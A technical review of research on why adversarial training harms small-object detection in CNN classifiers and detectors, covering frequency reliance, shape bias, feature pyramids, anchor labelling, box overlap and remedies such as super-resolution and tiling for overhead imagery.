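*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) introduced images that combine one object's shape with another's surface texture, to test whether networks recognise objects by shape or by texture. A standard ResNet-50 classified an image of a cat's shape covered in elephant skin as an elephant.

Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, applied the idea to adversarial training. They altered images from Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 257 categories, and counted how many each network still recognised, out of those it had recognised before the change. Adversarial training at ε = 8 had cut clean accuracy from 83.3% to 66.4%. To check whether lower clean accuracy alone explained the results, they also tested an undertrained standard network with 69.0% clean accuracy.

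| Alteration | Standard | Undertrained | Adversarial, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-pass filter | 15.8 | 14.5 | 71.1 |
| High-pass filter | 16.5 | 17.6 | 3.6 |
| Textures replaced with those of paintings | 16.8 | 9.8 | 19.8 |
| Pixel values pushed almost to black and white | 20.0 | 23.1 | 51.9 |
| Image cut into a 4×4 grid and shuffled | 51.5 | 33.4 | 20.1 |

The undertrained network behaved much like the standard one on filtered images, so weak training alone does not explain the change. Zhang and Zhu concluded that adversarially trained networks depend more on shape and less on texture. Even training at a small budget, ε = 1, raised the score on the nearly black-and-white images from 20.0% to 34.8%, though it lowered clean accuracy by 4 points.

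Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper (2023), in *An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training*, repeated this kind of test on more networks and found a much weaker effect of frequency. They used ImageNet classifiers, mostly scored on 16 broad categories. With a budget of 4, adversarial training raised the share of conflicting images that ResNet-50 classified by shape from 17% to 43%, but its accuracy on low-pass images barely changed (39.0% to 38.5%). Its accuracy on high-pass images fell from 33.7% to 30.7%. That is a relative loss of 9%, compared with 6% on a test that altered only colour, so little of the high-pass loss was specific to fine detail. A transformer, XCiT-S12, lost far more accuracy on high-pass images, falling from 69.8% to 37.0%.

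The two studies used different filters, and Gavrikov and colleagues averaged over several strengths of filtering, which can hide a large effect at one strength. Their most striking result was that adversarial training cut ResNet-50's accuracy on images with reduced contrast from 84% to 29%. This fits the linear rule better than the blur, because the rule discards anything faint, whether or not it is fine. The network would then be at risk of missing a grey car on a grey road at any size, but it might detect a small white car on asphalt fairly reliably.

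Other researchers dispute the division into shape and texture. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) found that individual units in robust networks don't strongly favour either shape or texture and instead detect simple, low-level features. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports that an adversarially trained network's preference for shape is well below the human range, and that the network groups images mainly by scene rather than by object shape.

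Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, question the premise that standard networks depend on texture. They removed one kind of cue at a time instead of setting two in conflict. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut the image into a 6×6 grid and shuffled the pieces. They concluded that such networks rely mainly on local shape. If so, adversarial training cannot be removing a dependence on texture, at least not in the simple sense of the 2018 paper.

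Their pieces were about 37 pixels wide, so a whole 15×6-pixel car would fit inside one. The distinction between shape and texture fits such small targets poorly because a car's outline and surface markings both consist of details a few pixels across. A network that prefers shape but ignores high frequencies would lose the car's shape along with its texture.

### Noise in every band

Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, reported a result that at first seems to contradict the others. They tested 14 people and 76 networks on ImageNet photographs with the contrast lowered to 20%. They added noise confined to one narrow band of frequencies and measured how much it took to reduce accuracy to 50%. If a little noise in a band greatly reduces accuracy, the person or network relies on that band.

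People relied on a band of frequencies one octave wide, meaning that the highest frequency is twice the lowest. It ran from about 28 to 56 cycles per image, or 8 to 4 pixels per cycle. The networks' bands were 2.3 to 6.0 octaves wide, and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 had the widest. Among ResNet-50s trained against increasingly strong attacks, the band widened as robustness rose. By this measure, adversarial training makes a network sensitive to noise at more frequencies, whereas Yin and colleagues found that it reduces sensitivity to noise at high frequencies.

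The reduced contrast may explain part of the disagreement. Gavrikov and colleagues' results suggest that an adversarially trained network already performs poorly at low contrast, so a little noise in almost any band could push its accuracy below 50%. The width of the band would then reflect a general weakness with low-contrast images. Subramanian and colleagues consider their results broadly compatible with a reliance on low frequencies, since the networks' bands centre on low ones. They also note that in people too, adding noise to a band gives different results from filtering it out.

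Wang, Wu and colleagues saw a similar complication on CIFAR-10. Their adversarially trained network ignored the very highest frequencies but, unlike the standard network, responded to images containing only cycles shorter than 8 pixels. Adversarially trained networks therefore do not always rely on low frequencies alone, and the middle range matters for small vehicles.

### Is the loss of detail necessary?

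If ignoring fine detail is what makes a network robust, then robustness necessarily makes small objects harder to detect. But if the network ignores detail only as a side effect of adversarial training, it could in principle keep the detail and still resist attacks. Methods that amplify high frequencies to detect tiny objects would then have detail to amplify.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus*, attribute the robustness of adversarially trained networks to greater attention to low frequencies. Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023), in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, propose that a preference for low frequencies partly explains why networks trained to resemble the brain are more robust. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* measured which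 stripes individual units respond to and found that the preferences of robust networks were closer to those in a monkey's visual cortex.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, tested whether the link between frequency reliance and robustness is causal. They began with networks trained to match recordings of human brain activity. The more robust networks relied less on the highest octave of spatial frequencies, with cycles of 2 to 4 pixels (rank correlation with robustness −0.81), and more on cycles of 4 to 8 pixels (0.98) and the very lowest frequencies (0.87).

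Shao and colleagues then trained ordinary networks to prefer particular frequencies. In 30% or 50% of the training images, they scrambled the arrangement of every pattern outside a chosen band, so that only that band showed the object. Networks pushed towards the 4-to-8-pixel band became less robust, despite the near-perfect correlation. Those pushed towards low frequencies became slightly more robust at best, even though their preferences had shifted much further than those of the brain-matched networks. The researchers concluded that the shift is probably a by-product of other changes in what the network learns.

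None of their networks had adversarial training, so the conclusion may not apply to networks that did. But the hand-smoothed filters on CIFAR-10 support it, as does Yin and colleagues' observation that a standard network is vulnerable at nearly every frequency. An attacker who can no longer use high frequencies therefore finds damaging changes at low ones. Discarding fine detail is evidently not enough to make a network robust. It is still unknown whether a network can become robust without discarding any.

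### From classifiers to detectors

If a network uses only detail with wavelengths of 8 pixels or longer, the finest detail it can use has about 19 cycles across a 150-pixel ImageNet object but fewer than two across a 15-pixel car. Classifier results may therefore understate the damage to small targets, because the objects in classifier tests have much more coarse detail.

CIFAR-10 is a partial exception. Its images are 32×32 pixels, so its objects are about as large as COCO's largest small objects. The filtered network's loss of only 4 points suggests that objects of this size remain recognisable without their finest detail. But a CIFAR-10 classifier only has to choose between ten classes for one object in a known place. A detector also has to find each object, separate it from its neighbours and draw a box around it.

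Only one of these studies tested a detector, and that detector had ordinary training. Wang, Wu and colleagues ran RetinaNet, a one-stage detector with a feature pyramid, on COCO photographs from which they had removed frequencies above 128 cycles per image. In a photograph 640 pixels wide, that removes cycles shorter than 5 pixels. AP fell from 35.6 to 27.5. They suggested that fine detail matters most for smaller objects, but gave no scores by size. In 1,684 of the 5,000 images, the detector recognised some objects better without the fine detail. The test also overstates how much a detector needs fine detail, because RetinaNet had never trained on filtered images.

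Adversarially trained detectors could inherit reduced sensitivity to fine detail directly from a classifier. The better COCO recipe of Li, Chen and Hu starts from a backbone adversarially trained on ImageNet, so any such reduction is present when detector training begins. Fine-tuning on COCO might restore some of the sensitivity or reduce it further. No known study has measured which frequencies a detector uses before and after fine-tuning.

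The closest evidence for overhead images comes from Burgert and colleagues, who compared standard classifiers and found that those trained on remote-sensing images rely more on texture than those trained on everyday photographs. Adversarial training might therefore remove more of what an overhead classifier uses. However, the textures could be those of farmland or forest, which are of little use for finding a car.

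### A direct test on small overhead targets

A direct test would compare a standard and an adversarially trained detector that are otherwise identical and learn from the same overhead images, with a random-noise control as before. Four measurements would bear on fine detail:

1. Remove one band of frequencies at a time from clean test images and record the fall in AP for each size of object. If adversarial training has taught the detector to ignore cycles of 2 to 8 pixels, removing them should hardly affect it, while the standard detector should lose accuracy on its smallest targets.
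2. Retrain the standard detector on blurred images, increasing the blur until its AP on small vehicles matches that of the adversarially trained detector. If lost detail is the whole explanation, the same blur should also reproduce the loss on medium and large objects.
3. Paste the same vehicle onto the same road at several sizes and several contrasts. This separates a loss of fine detail from a loss of faint detail, which real images mix together.
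4. Place two vehicles side by side and widen the gap one pixel at a time. The narrowest gap at which the detector returns two correct boxes measures its resolution directly.

Repeating the measurements on images enlarged to twice their width and height would be a useful check. Enlargement adds no information about a car, but it turns a 3-pixel cycle into a 6-pixel one. If both detectors are trained at the new size and small-vehicle AP rises more for the adversarially trained one, then that network had not been using detail present in the original images.

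## Feature pyramids, training labels and box overlap

Three parts of a detector outside its backbone treat objects differently by size: the feature pyramid, the rules that turn true boxes into training labels, and the overlap test that decides whether a predicted box is correct. All three put small objects at a disadvantage even after ordinary training. They can explain part of the accuracy lost to adversarial training only if that training makes the disadvantage worse.

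### How a feature pyramid works

The standard design comes from Lin, Dollár and colleagues (2016), in *Feature Pyramid Networks for Object Detection*. A backbone computes its feature maps in stages, each with half the resolution of the one before. Lin and colleagues take the last map from each of four stages, C2 to C5, with strides of 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels. C5 comes from the deepest layers and is the best guide to what the scene contains, while C2 is the best guide to exactly where things are. The pyramid combines them, starting at the coarse end:

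1. Convert C5 to a standard format of 256 values per cell.
2. Double the width and height of the result by copying each cell into a 2×2 block.
3. Convert C4 to the same format and add it, cell by cell.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with C3, then with C2.
5. Smooth each of the four combined maps slightly to give P5, P4, P3 and P2.

The copying from coarse maps to fine ones is the top-down path, and the additions in step 3 are the lateral connections.

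The second stage of Faster R-CNN takes the features for each proposed box from one of these maps. For a box of width w and height h, the level is

$$k=\left\lfloor k_0+\log_2\frac{\sqrt{wh}}{224}\right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down, 224 is the usual image width in ImageNet training, and k₀ is 4. For the 15×6 car, the formula gives level −1, three levels finer than any map in the pyramid, so the detector has to use P2. It also uses P2 for every other box below 112 pixels in size. The second stage therefore treats a car and a 100-pixel lorry alike.

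Lin and colleagues enlarge a typical COCO photograph by a factor of 1.67, as *PBCAT* does, so P2, the finest map, handles objects up to 67 pixels in the original, including all the small ones and many medium ones. If adversarial training damaged only P2, medium objects should lose nearly as much as small ones. In Li and colleagues' results for Faster R-CNN, however, the relative loss on medium objects was 27%, much closer to the 23% on large objects than to the 38% on small ones. This makes it less likely that damage to P2 alone explains the COCO results, though the argument is only rough because the first stage divides objects between levels differently.

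### From the coarsest map to the finest

*You Should Look at All Objects* (2022) writes the pyramid as a chain of equations. Substituting each into the next gives the finest map:

$$P_2=S\big(L_2(C_2)+U_2L_3(C_3)+U_4L_4(C_4)+U_8L_5(C_5)\big)$$

Here L is the conversion at each level, U enlarges a map by the factor shown, and S is the final smoothing. Lin and colleagues put no non-linear steps in these layers, so a disturbance in C5 adds a converted and enlarged copy of itself to P2, whatever the other maps contain.

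Each C5 cell covers an 8×8 block of P2, or 32×32 pixels in the image. The car spans only about 4×1.5 P2 cells, so a disturbance in a C5 cell usually affects the car and the road around it equally. Such a uniform change is unlikely to shift one edge of the car's box by a pixel or two, but it could lower the vehicle score across the whole block. That would fit the earlier finding that the extra loss on small objects under attack comes from misclassification. An attacker could also lower the score without altering the car's own pixels, by changing others in the wide area that feeds into the C5 cell.

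Adversarial training could reduce clean accuracy through the same path. If it made C5 less informative, every cell of P2 would receive poorer context. The detector might instead learn to give the coarse maps less weight, losing context it could safely have used on clean images. Both are plausible, but no known study has measured either effect.

*Purifying, Labeling, and Utilizing* (2025) describes a related weakness in ordinary detectors, in which noisy low-frequency content in the finest feature map obscures small objects. Splitting such a map by frequency showed traffic lights, vehicles and pedestrians in the high frequencies and the general street scene in the low ones. The top-down path could contribute to this weakness, because its blocks of copied cells are low-frequency content. However, the classifier results on adversarial training and frequency don't carry over directly, because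 they concern frequencies in photographs rather than in feature maps.

### Removing and disturbing parts of the pyramid

Lin and colleagues removed parts of the pyramid and retrained the detector after each change, using clean COCO images and the same set of proposed boxes. The table shows average precision (AP).

| Second-stage features | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pyramid | 17.8 | 37.7 | 45.8 |
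| No top-down path | 10.9 | 24.4 | 38.5 |
| No lateral connections | 13.3 | 35.2 | 45.3 |
| P2 for every box | 17.3 | 37.3 | 45.6 |

Detection of small objects depends on both routes into P2. Without the top-down path, small objects lost 39% of their AP, compared with 16% for large objects. Without the lateral connections, small objects lost 25% and large objects lost 1%.

Removing the lateral connections deprives the pyramid of fine, well-located features but barely lowers AP for large objects. If adversarial training only made the fine maps useless, it should also have barely affected large objects, yet they lost 23% of their AP. Some of the damage must therefore be in features that the detector uses for objects of every size.

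Liu and Cui (2025), in *CEM-FBGTinyDet*, found that P2 and P3 alone were nearly as accurate on the overhead images of AI-TOD as the full pyramid from P2 to P6. They conclude that the coarser levels contribute almost nothing to detecting tiny objects. Lin and colleagues' results suggest a narrower conclusion, that a detector doesn't need to detect cars on P5. P2 and P3 normally contain features passed down from C5, so a disturbance in C5 can still reach them.

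*SET*, a method for detecting tiny objects, comes closest to adversarial training of the pyramid itself. During training it perturbs each pyramid map, within a limit, in the direction that raises the classification loss. This part of the method raised the clean COCO score of an FCOS detector from 36.4 to 37.0 AP. The gain was 0.7 points on AI-TOD's "tiny" size class and 0.4 on its "small" and "medium" classes. Attacking features during training therefore need not harm detection of small objects, and here it slightly helped. This does not show that attacking pixels could be made harmless in the same way, because the perturbation in *SET* enters after the backbone, which never processes altered images. The published COCO comparison also covers only clean accuracy.

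Li and colleagues suggest that multi-scale features "fail to work properly under the attack". On small objects in clean images, Faster R-CNN led the single-scale DN-DETR by 25% after standard training and by 20% after adversarial training. Its lead was 6% under the classification attack. The corresponding leads for FCOS were 36%, 31% and 21%. The two pyramid detectors therefore kept most of their advantage on clean images after adversarial training. The drop under attack supports the suggestion for Faster R-CNN but only weakly for FCOS, and the detectors differ from DN-DETR in many ways besides the pyramid.

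No known experiment attacks or robustly trains one pyramid level at a time. Without any new training, an experimenter could run a detector on an attacked image, replace its C5 map with the one from the clean image, and measure how much accuracy on small objects returns. Repeating this with C2, C3 and C4 would show which levels account for the lost accuracy.

### Training labels for a very small car

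The first stage of Faster R-CNN learns from anchors, which are reference boxes of fixed sizes and shapes centred on every cell. The smallest anchors, on P2, have an area of 32×32 pixels, and the area quadruples at each coarser level. In Lin and colleagues' version, an anchor counts as an object if its IoU with a true box exceeds 0.7, or if no other anchor has a higher IoU with that box. It counts as background if its IoU with every true box is below 0.3.

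The 15×6 car covers 90 pixels, so an anchor that contains all of it has an IoU of 90/1,024, or 0.09. An anchor can be labeled positive for this car only under the "no other anchor" clause. An anchor that cuts off one end of the car counts as background, although it contains most of the car. With these anchors, no object below about 27 pixels in size can pass the 0.7 threshold, and none below about 17.5 pixels can reach 0.3. Most objects in AI-TOD are smaller than 17.5 pixels.

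Liu and Cui's comparison on AI-TOD is consistent with this arithmetic. A standard Faster R-CNN scored 0.0 AP on "very tiny" objects, those below 8 pixels, and 7.2 on "tiny" objects, the class that includes the car. RFLA, which assigns labels by the area of the image each feature draws on, scored 9.3 and 24.8 on the same two classes. The underlying detectors may differ in other ways, so the labels may not account for the whole improvement.

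The attack cannot change these labels, because they depend only on the true boxes and the anchors. Adversarial training therefore starts with the same shortage of good examples as standard training. The shortage may do more harm in adversarial training, because Schmidt and colleagues found that robust learning can need more examples. No known study has tested this on detectors.

### Large objects and the shared loss

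FCOS trains on the cells inside each true box instead of using anchors. Its finest map has a stride of 8, so each cell spans 64 pixels and the car, with an area of 90 pixels, covers about 1.4 cells. An airliner measuring 200×200 pixels covers about 39 cells even at stride 32, about as many as 28 such cars. The training loss sums the errors over all these cells, and adversarial training uses that sum both to choose the perturbation and to update the weights.

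The imbalance affects the attack less than one might expect from the counts, because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient at each pixel. If raising a pixel would increase the airliner's loss by 3 units and reduce the car's by 1, PGD raises it, which makes the car easier to detect. But if a pixel affects only the car's loss, the airliner has no influence on which way PGD changes it. Changes around the airliner also don't limit changes around the car, because the limit applies to each pixel separately. Large objects can therefore weaken the attack on small ones only where both depend on the same pixels, presumably when they are close together. A weaker attack would leave the detector less robust on those cars, but it's hard to see why it would reduce accuracy on them in clean images.

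The weight update is more exposed to the imbalance because all objects share the backbone, and Lin and colleagues also apply the same classifier and box predictor at every pyramid level. In an image with one car and one airliner, the airliner supplies 97% of the object cells, so the update may favour features that suit airliners. Standard training has the same imbalance, so the imbalance can explain an additional drop in small-object detection only if the attack shifts the balance further towards large objects.

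Cell counts are also a poor guide to how much an object contributes to the gradient. In *Losing the name before the box*, a study of ordinary fine-tuning, Bui, Moon and colleagues (2026) excluded from the loss any background anchors that the original detector had confidently scored as objects. These were at most 0.39% of all anchors but supplied 37% to 67% of the gradient from background examples. Since a few badly wrong examples can outweigh thousands of easy ones, small vehicles may influence the update far more than their 1.4 cells suggest if the attack causes the detector to make its worst errors on them.

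Li and colleagues' COCO results allow a rough check, because their detectors match objects to predictions in different ways. If the number of cells per object were the main cause, FCOS should show an especially wide gap between small and large objects. It lost 38% of its AP on small objects and 25% on large ones, while Faster R-CNN lost 38% and 23%. DN-DETR, which pairs each object with a single prediction regardless of size, lost 36% and 20%. The gap is similar for all three detectors, so loss imbalance is at most a secondary cause on COCO.

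### Balancing classes instead of sizes

*Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection* addresses a similar problem between classes. It uses SSD, whose loss is an average over all the anchors matched to objects. The paper reports that one object with a very large loss, or one class with many objects, could dominate the attack and leave other objects in the image correctly detected.

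They made two changes. They capped the class loss and the box loss of each object, then averaged the loss within each class before averaging across the classes:

$$\mathcal{L}'=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{j=1}^{n_c}\big(\ell_{\mathrm{cls},j}+\ell_{\mathrm{box},j}\big)$$

C is the number of classes in the image and n_c is the number of matched anchors in class c. The published algorithm uses this balanced loss to guide the attack and the ordinary loss to update the weights.

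The table shows what such balancing would do in invented scenes, assuming that every cell has the same loss and that each object's number of matched anchors is proportional to the number of cells it covers. Small objects cover 1.4 cells and large ones 39.

| Objects in the image | Small objects' share, plain sum | Balanced by class | Equal weight per object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 car, 1 airliner | 3% | 50% | 50% |
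| 10 cars, 1 airliner | 26% | 50% | 91% |
| 100 cars, 1 airliner | 78% | 50% | 99% |
| 10 small boats, 1 large ship (same class) | 26% | 26% | 91% |

Class balancing corrects for object size only when size and class coincide, and even then it can raise or lower the small objects' share, depending on how many there are. It raises the share of a lone car beside an airliner but lowers the share of cars in a full car park, which already dominate the plain sum. It makes no difference to small boats in the same class as a large ship.

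The method made little difference when Li and colleagues tested it on PASCAL VOC with a stronger attack. With an ordinary backbone, their SSD detector scored 54.2 AP on clean images and 21.0 under the classification attack, compared with 54.8 and 20.7 for plain adversarial training. Starting from a robust backbone, it gained 2.5 points under attack and lost 0.8 on clean images. These scores are not split by object size. A version that balanced sizes would be easy to write, but no known study has tested one in adversarial training.

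### What a two-pixel error costs

If a predicted box has the right size but is d pixels too far to one side, and the true box is w pixels wide in that direction, then

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{w-d}{w+d}$$

When a predicted box is off along only one axis, the object's size along the other axis cancels out of the overlap ratio. For a car pointing across the image, an error across its 6-pixel width therefore reduces overlap far more than the same error along its 15-pixel length.

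| Box width (pixels) | IoU after a 2-pixel shift | Largest shift with IoU of at least 0.5 | Largest shift with IoU of at least 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.50 | 2 pixels | 1.1 pixels |
| 15 | 0.76 | 5 pixels | 2.6 pixels |
| 30 | 0.88 | 10 pixels | 5.3 pixels |
| 60 | 0.94 | 20 pixels | 10.6 pixels |

At an overlap threshold of 0.5, a box can be off by up to a third of its width and still count as a match. If adversarial training makes every box less accurate by the same number of pixels, boxes around small objects will fall below the threshold first. If the errors grow in proportion to the box, as the box attacks on COCO suggested for Faster R-CNN, objects of all sizes will be affected equally.

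Overlap also matters during training. The second stage of Faster R-CNN normally treats a proposed box as an object if its IoU with a true box is at least 0.5, and as background otherwise. On an attacked training image, the first stage might place its proposal 3 pixels to one side. For a 60-pixel lorry, the IoU is still 0.90, so the second stage is trained to classify the box as a lorry. For a car 6 pixels wide, the IoU is 0.33, so the second stage is trained to classify a box containing half the car as background. Over many images, this could teach the detector to reject small vehicles on clean images too. This is one of the few ways box geometry could cause misclassification, but no known experiment has tested for it.

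Comparing AP at different IoU thresholds shows how much of the drop in clean accuracy comes from loosely fitting boxes. In Li and colleagues' results, adversarial training lowered Faster R-CNN's AP from 62.2 to 49.3 at a threshold of 0.5 and from 44.0 to 31.6 at 0.75. FCOS's AP fell from 60.9 to 46.6 and from 45.4 to 32.4 at the same thresholds. The absolute drops are similar at both thresholds, but the relative drops are somewhat larger at 0.75 (28% against 21% for Faster R-CNN). Most of the drop therefore occurs even when loosely fitting boxes count as correct. However, these scores cover objects of all sizes, and a threshold of 0.5 is already strict for a car 6 pixels wide.

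### Ranking and box movement after ordinary fine-tuning

Bui and colleagues tested this geometry without any adversarial attack. They fine-tuned pre-trained detectors on small sets of images, mainly of tabletop objects and damaged cars, then tested them on objects in COCO photographs from categories absent from those sets. They measured coverage, the share of these objects for which at least one of the detector's top 300 boxes reached a given IoU, ignoring class labels. After fine-tuning on the tabletop set, Faster R-CNN's coverage fell from 95.1% to 85.1% at an IoU of 0.5, and from 84.3% to 66.6% at 0.7.

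Box movement would produce a larger fall at the stricter threshold. It should also make small objects lose more than large ones, which happened in four of the seven combinations of detector and image set. Faster R-CNN and OWLv2 lost about 50 points on objects below 256 square pixels, the size range that includes the 15×6 car. One fine-tuned RF-DETR detector lost 13.1 points on objects in that range but 1.7 on those of at least 1,024 square pixels.

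Two of the three exceptions involve YOLOX, which covered only 40.1% of the smallest objects before fine-tuning and so had less coverage to lose. In the third, OWLv2 lost more coverage on the largest objects than on the next size down, although coverage of the two groups had started only 1.5 points apart. Neither starting coverage nor geometry easily explains that difference.

For small shifts, the IoU formula predicts that overlap falls by about 2 units for each unit of d/w. Bui and colleagues found that larger shifts went with larger losses of overlap in all ten of their conditions, but they did not find the predicted coefficient of 2 in any of them. Their estimate of the coefficient depended more on the fitting method than on the detector.

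Bui and colleagues also separated boxes that had moved from boxes that had only dropped out of the top 300. YOLOX produces 8,400 candidate boxes per image. When they counted all of them, the fall in coverage at an IoU of 0.5 shrank from 10.5 to 0.8 points on the tabletop set and from 17.8 to 2.4 on the car set. The fine-tuned detector still placed boxes on nearly all the objects it had found before, but ranked many of those boxes too low to make the top 300. At an IoU of 0.7, between a third and a half of the fall remained. With Faster R-CNN, box movement accounted for 7% and 16% of the fall at 0.5 on the two sets, but 71% and 85% at 0.7.

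This split applies to objects of at least 1,024 square pixels, for which a two-pixel shift in the box rarely matters at an IoU threshold of 0.5. For a car 6 pixels wide, the same shift across its width reduces the IoU to 0.5, so box movement probably accounts for more of the loss than it does for the larger objects.

Recognition suffered more than box placement. OWLv2 finds objects from text labels, so it could still name the missing categories, but it lost 87% of its AP on them and only a fifth of its coverage at 0.5. Li and colleagues' analysis of adversarially trained detectors is consistent with this, because the attack on classification mainly made them miss objects or report objects in empty background. However, such an attack would be expected to cause these errors, so the result provides little evidence about errors on clean images.

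Fine-tuning on new categories is an imperfect stand-in for adversarial training, which keeps the categories and alters the images. Bui and colleagues' method would still be easy to apply here, since it needs only the detector before and after training. For an adversarially trained YOLOX on overhead images, one could count the top 300 boxes and then all candidates, separately for each object size. This would show whether the detector still places boxes on small vehicles but ranks them too low, or no longer places them accurately.

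## Attempts to recover small-object accuracy

If we know why adversarial training harms small objects, removing that cause should restore more accuracy on small objects than on large ones. Few studies of remedies allow this check, because most report a single average over all object sizes or test detectors that never had adversarial training. The best-supported remedy is an adversarially pre-trained backbone. In Li and colleagues' tests on PASCAL VOC, a training recipe built on such a backbone recovered about half of the accuracy Faster R-CNN had lost on clean images (from 58.5 to 69.7 AP, against 80.4 with standard training). On COCO, however, small objects still had the largest relative loss.

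### Finer sensing, enlargement and tiling

A sensor with a finer ground sample distance measures light from more points on a car, so it can record a windscreen or a gap between cars that a coarser sensor would average away. Enlarging an existing image makes the car cover more cells of the detector's feature maps, but the extra pixels are only computed from those already there.

In *The Effects of Super-Resolution on Object Detection Performance in Satellite Imagery*, Shermeyer and Van Etten (2018) compared detection of xView's vehicles, aircraft and boats with and without super-resolution. They simulated coarser satellites by blurring and shrinking the 30 cm images, and trained a separate YOLO-family detector at each resolution. They then repeated the training on images enlarged by VDSR, a network trained on pairs of sharp and degraded images to fill in plausible detail. AP is measured at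 a lenient IoU threshold of 0.25 because many of the cars are only about 10 pixels long.

| Ground sample distance | As sensed | Enlarged 2× | Enlarged 4× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cm | 53 | 60 | not tested |
| 60 cm | 49 | 52 | 59 |
| 1.2 m | 41 | 41 | 39 |
| 2.4 m | 21 | 22 | 25 |
| 4.8 m | 11 | 13 | 10 |

Enlargement clearly helped only at the two finest resolutions. At 1.2 m per pixel, a 4.5 m car is less than four pixels long, which leaves little detail to enlarge.

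The 60 cm images, enlarged four times in each direction, scored higher than the real 30 cm images (59 against 53), although the 30 cm images contain more information. Each score has an error margin of two to three points, so the lead is uncertain, but it suggests that the detector was limited at 30 cm by how few cells each object covered as well as by missing detail. Shermeyer and Van Etten also found that accuracy rose sharply once objects exceeded about 20 pixels. They did not train a detector on images enlarged by plain interpolation, so their results cannot show how much the filled-in detail contributed.

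Tiling cuts a large image into overlapping pieces and runs the detector on each. *Slicing Aided Hyper Inference and Fine-tuning for Small Object Detection* (2022) reports that tiling raised AP by up to 6.8% on VisDrone and xView, and that fine-tuning on the tiles added 14.5% for small objects. Becker, Bayer and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sliced Inference Pay Off?*, point out that researchers usually measure such gains against a detector that receives the whole image at low resolution. A tile shows each object at a larger scale, and a larger input image would do the same.

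They tested this by training detectors at the resolutions they compared. On VisDrone, raising the input from 1,280 to 2,048 pixels increased AP by 3.8 to 5.3 points for seven YOLO detectors. They put the typical VisDrone image at about 1,360 pixels on its longer side, so most of the increase in input size enlarges such an image beyond the resolution at which it was captured. The 2,048-pixel detectors also beat 1,280-pixel detectors with added tiles by about three points when the tiled version merged its results box by box, as is usual.

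Tiling still added 1.1 to 1.5 points at 2,048 pixels with a method that merges the detector's raw predictions before selecting the final boxes. For the five detectors first tested, almost all of this gain was on objects below 16 pixels. On DOTA, where many images are several thousand pixels wide and must be shrunk for a single pass, the same method beat the best single pass at 2,048 pixels by 4.3 to 5.6 points. Tiling therefore helps most when processing the image in a single pass would discard detail that the sensor recorded.

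None of these detectors were adversarially trained, so the results show that larger inputs help small objects in general, not that they reverse the loss from adversarial training. The COCO results give some reason to doubt that they do. If Li and colleagues enlarged their photographs in the usual way, small objects lost 38% of their AP despite the larger inputs.

### Where the attacker's budget applies

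Whether extra pixels help under attack depends on where they come from and which version of the image the attacker can change. In the earlier Gaussian model, the same 10×10 object, with its mix of strong and weak pixels, can be enlarged to 20×20 by copying each pixel into a 2×2 block. Alternatively, a finer sensor could record 20×20 pixels with the same mix of contrasts and independent noise of the same strength. The table gives the error of the best rule under attack.

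| Attacker's limit | 10×10 as sensed | Enlarged to 20×20 | Sensed at 20×20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 grey levels per pixel, before or after enlargement | 22.7% | 22.7% | 6.7% |
| Total (L2) change of 40, before enlargement | 30.1% | 30.1% | 2.1% |
| Total (L2) change of 40, after enlargement | 30.1% | 15.4% | 2.1% |

Enlarging an image by copying each pixel into four does not change the effect of an attack with a per-pixel limit. The attacker can change the four copies separately, but does the most damage by changing them all the same way, which is equivalent to changing the original pixel. A finer sensor helps because the noise in the new pixels is independent and averages out. It would help less if its pixels collected less light and were noisier.

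The 15.4% comes from how the budget is defined. Replacing each pixel with four copies doubles the L2 norm of any change, so a fixed limit of 40 on the enlarged image allows changes only half as large as the same limit would on the original. An experimenter who used such a limit could wrongly conclude that enlarging the image defends against attacks.

Printed patches have a fixed size on the ground. A finer sensor captures both the patch and the car in more pixels, so the patch still hides the same share of the car. The finer sensor may even record details of the patch's pattern that a coarser one would blur.

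Resizing can also make an attack look weak. Winter and colleagues tested AFOG, an attack that resizes each image before altering it, on a DETR detector that scored 80.3 AP on unaltered PASCAL VOC photographs. The attack cut this to 13.2 at the resized dimensions, but the detector scored 66.6 after they returned the altered images to their original size. AFOG's gradient calculation did not include that second resizing, but an attacker who knew about it could add it, so the recovery is not evidence that resizing protects a detector. The same caution applies to tiles, which show each object at several positions and sometimes several scales.

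### Perturbing features instead of pixels

*SET*, the 2025 method that perturbs pyramid features during training, limits the perturbation ε of each pyramid map P to a size ρ. The loss it minimises has two parts:

$$\max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho}\mathcal{L}(P+\epsilon)=\Big[\max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho}\mathcal{L}(P+\epsilon)-\mathcal{L}(P)\Big]+\mathcal{L}(P)$$

The part in brackets measures how steeply the loss rises around the current features, and the last term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. Training therefore favours features that still give the right class after a small disturbance.

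Such training does not necessarily protect a detector against altered pixels. The limit ρ applies to changes in feature values, and altering pixels by a few grey levels may shift the features by much more than ρ, because each backbone layer can amplify the disturbance. The backbone trains only on clean images, so it is not trained to damp such changes. This may also be why the method avoids the usual loss of accuracy on clean images, because the backbone can keep using faint pixel detail that an attacker could overwrite.

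*SET* also smooths the background in the feature maps. Its supplement gives the combined results of both parts on AI-TOD by object size. All three detectors below use a transformer backbone, and each cell shows AP before and after adding *SET*.

| Detector | Below 8 pixels | 8 to 16 | 16 to 32 | Above 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 2.7 → 3.1 | 11.6 → 13.2 | 16.4 → 21.4 | 23.7 → 31.1 |
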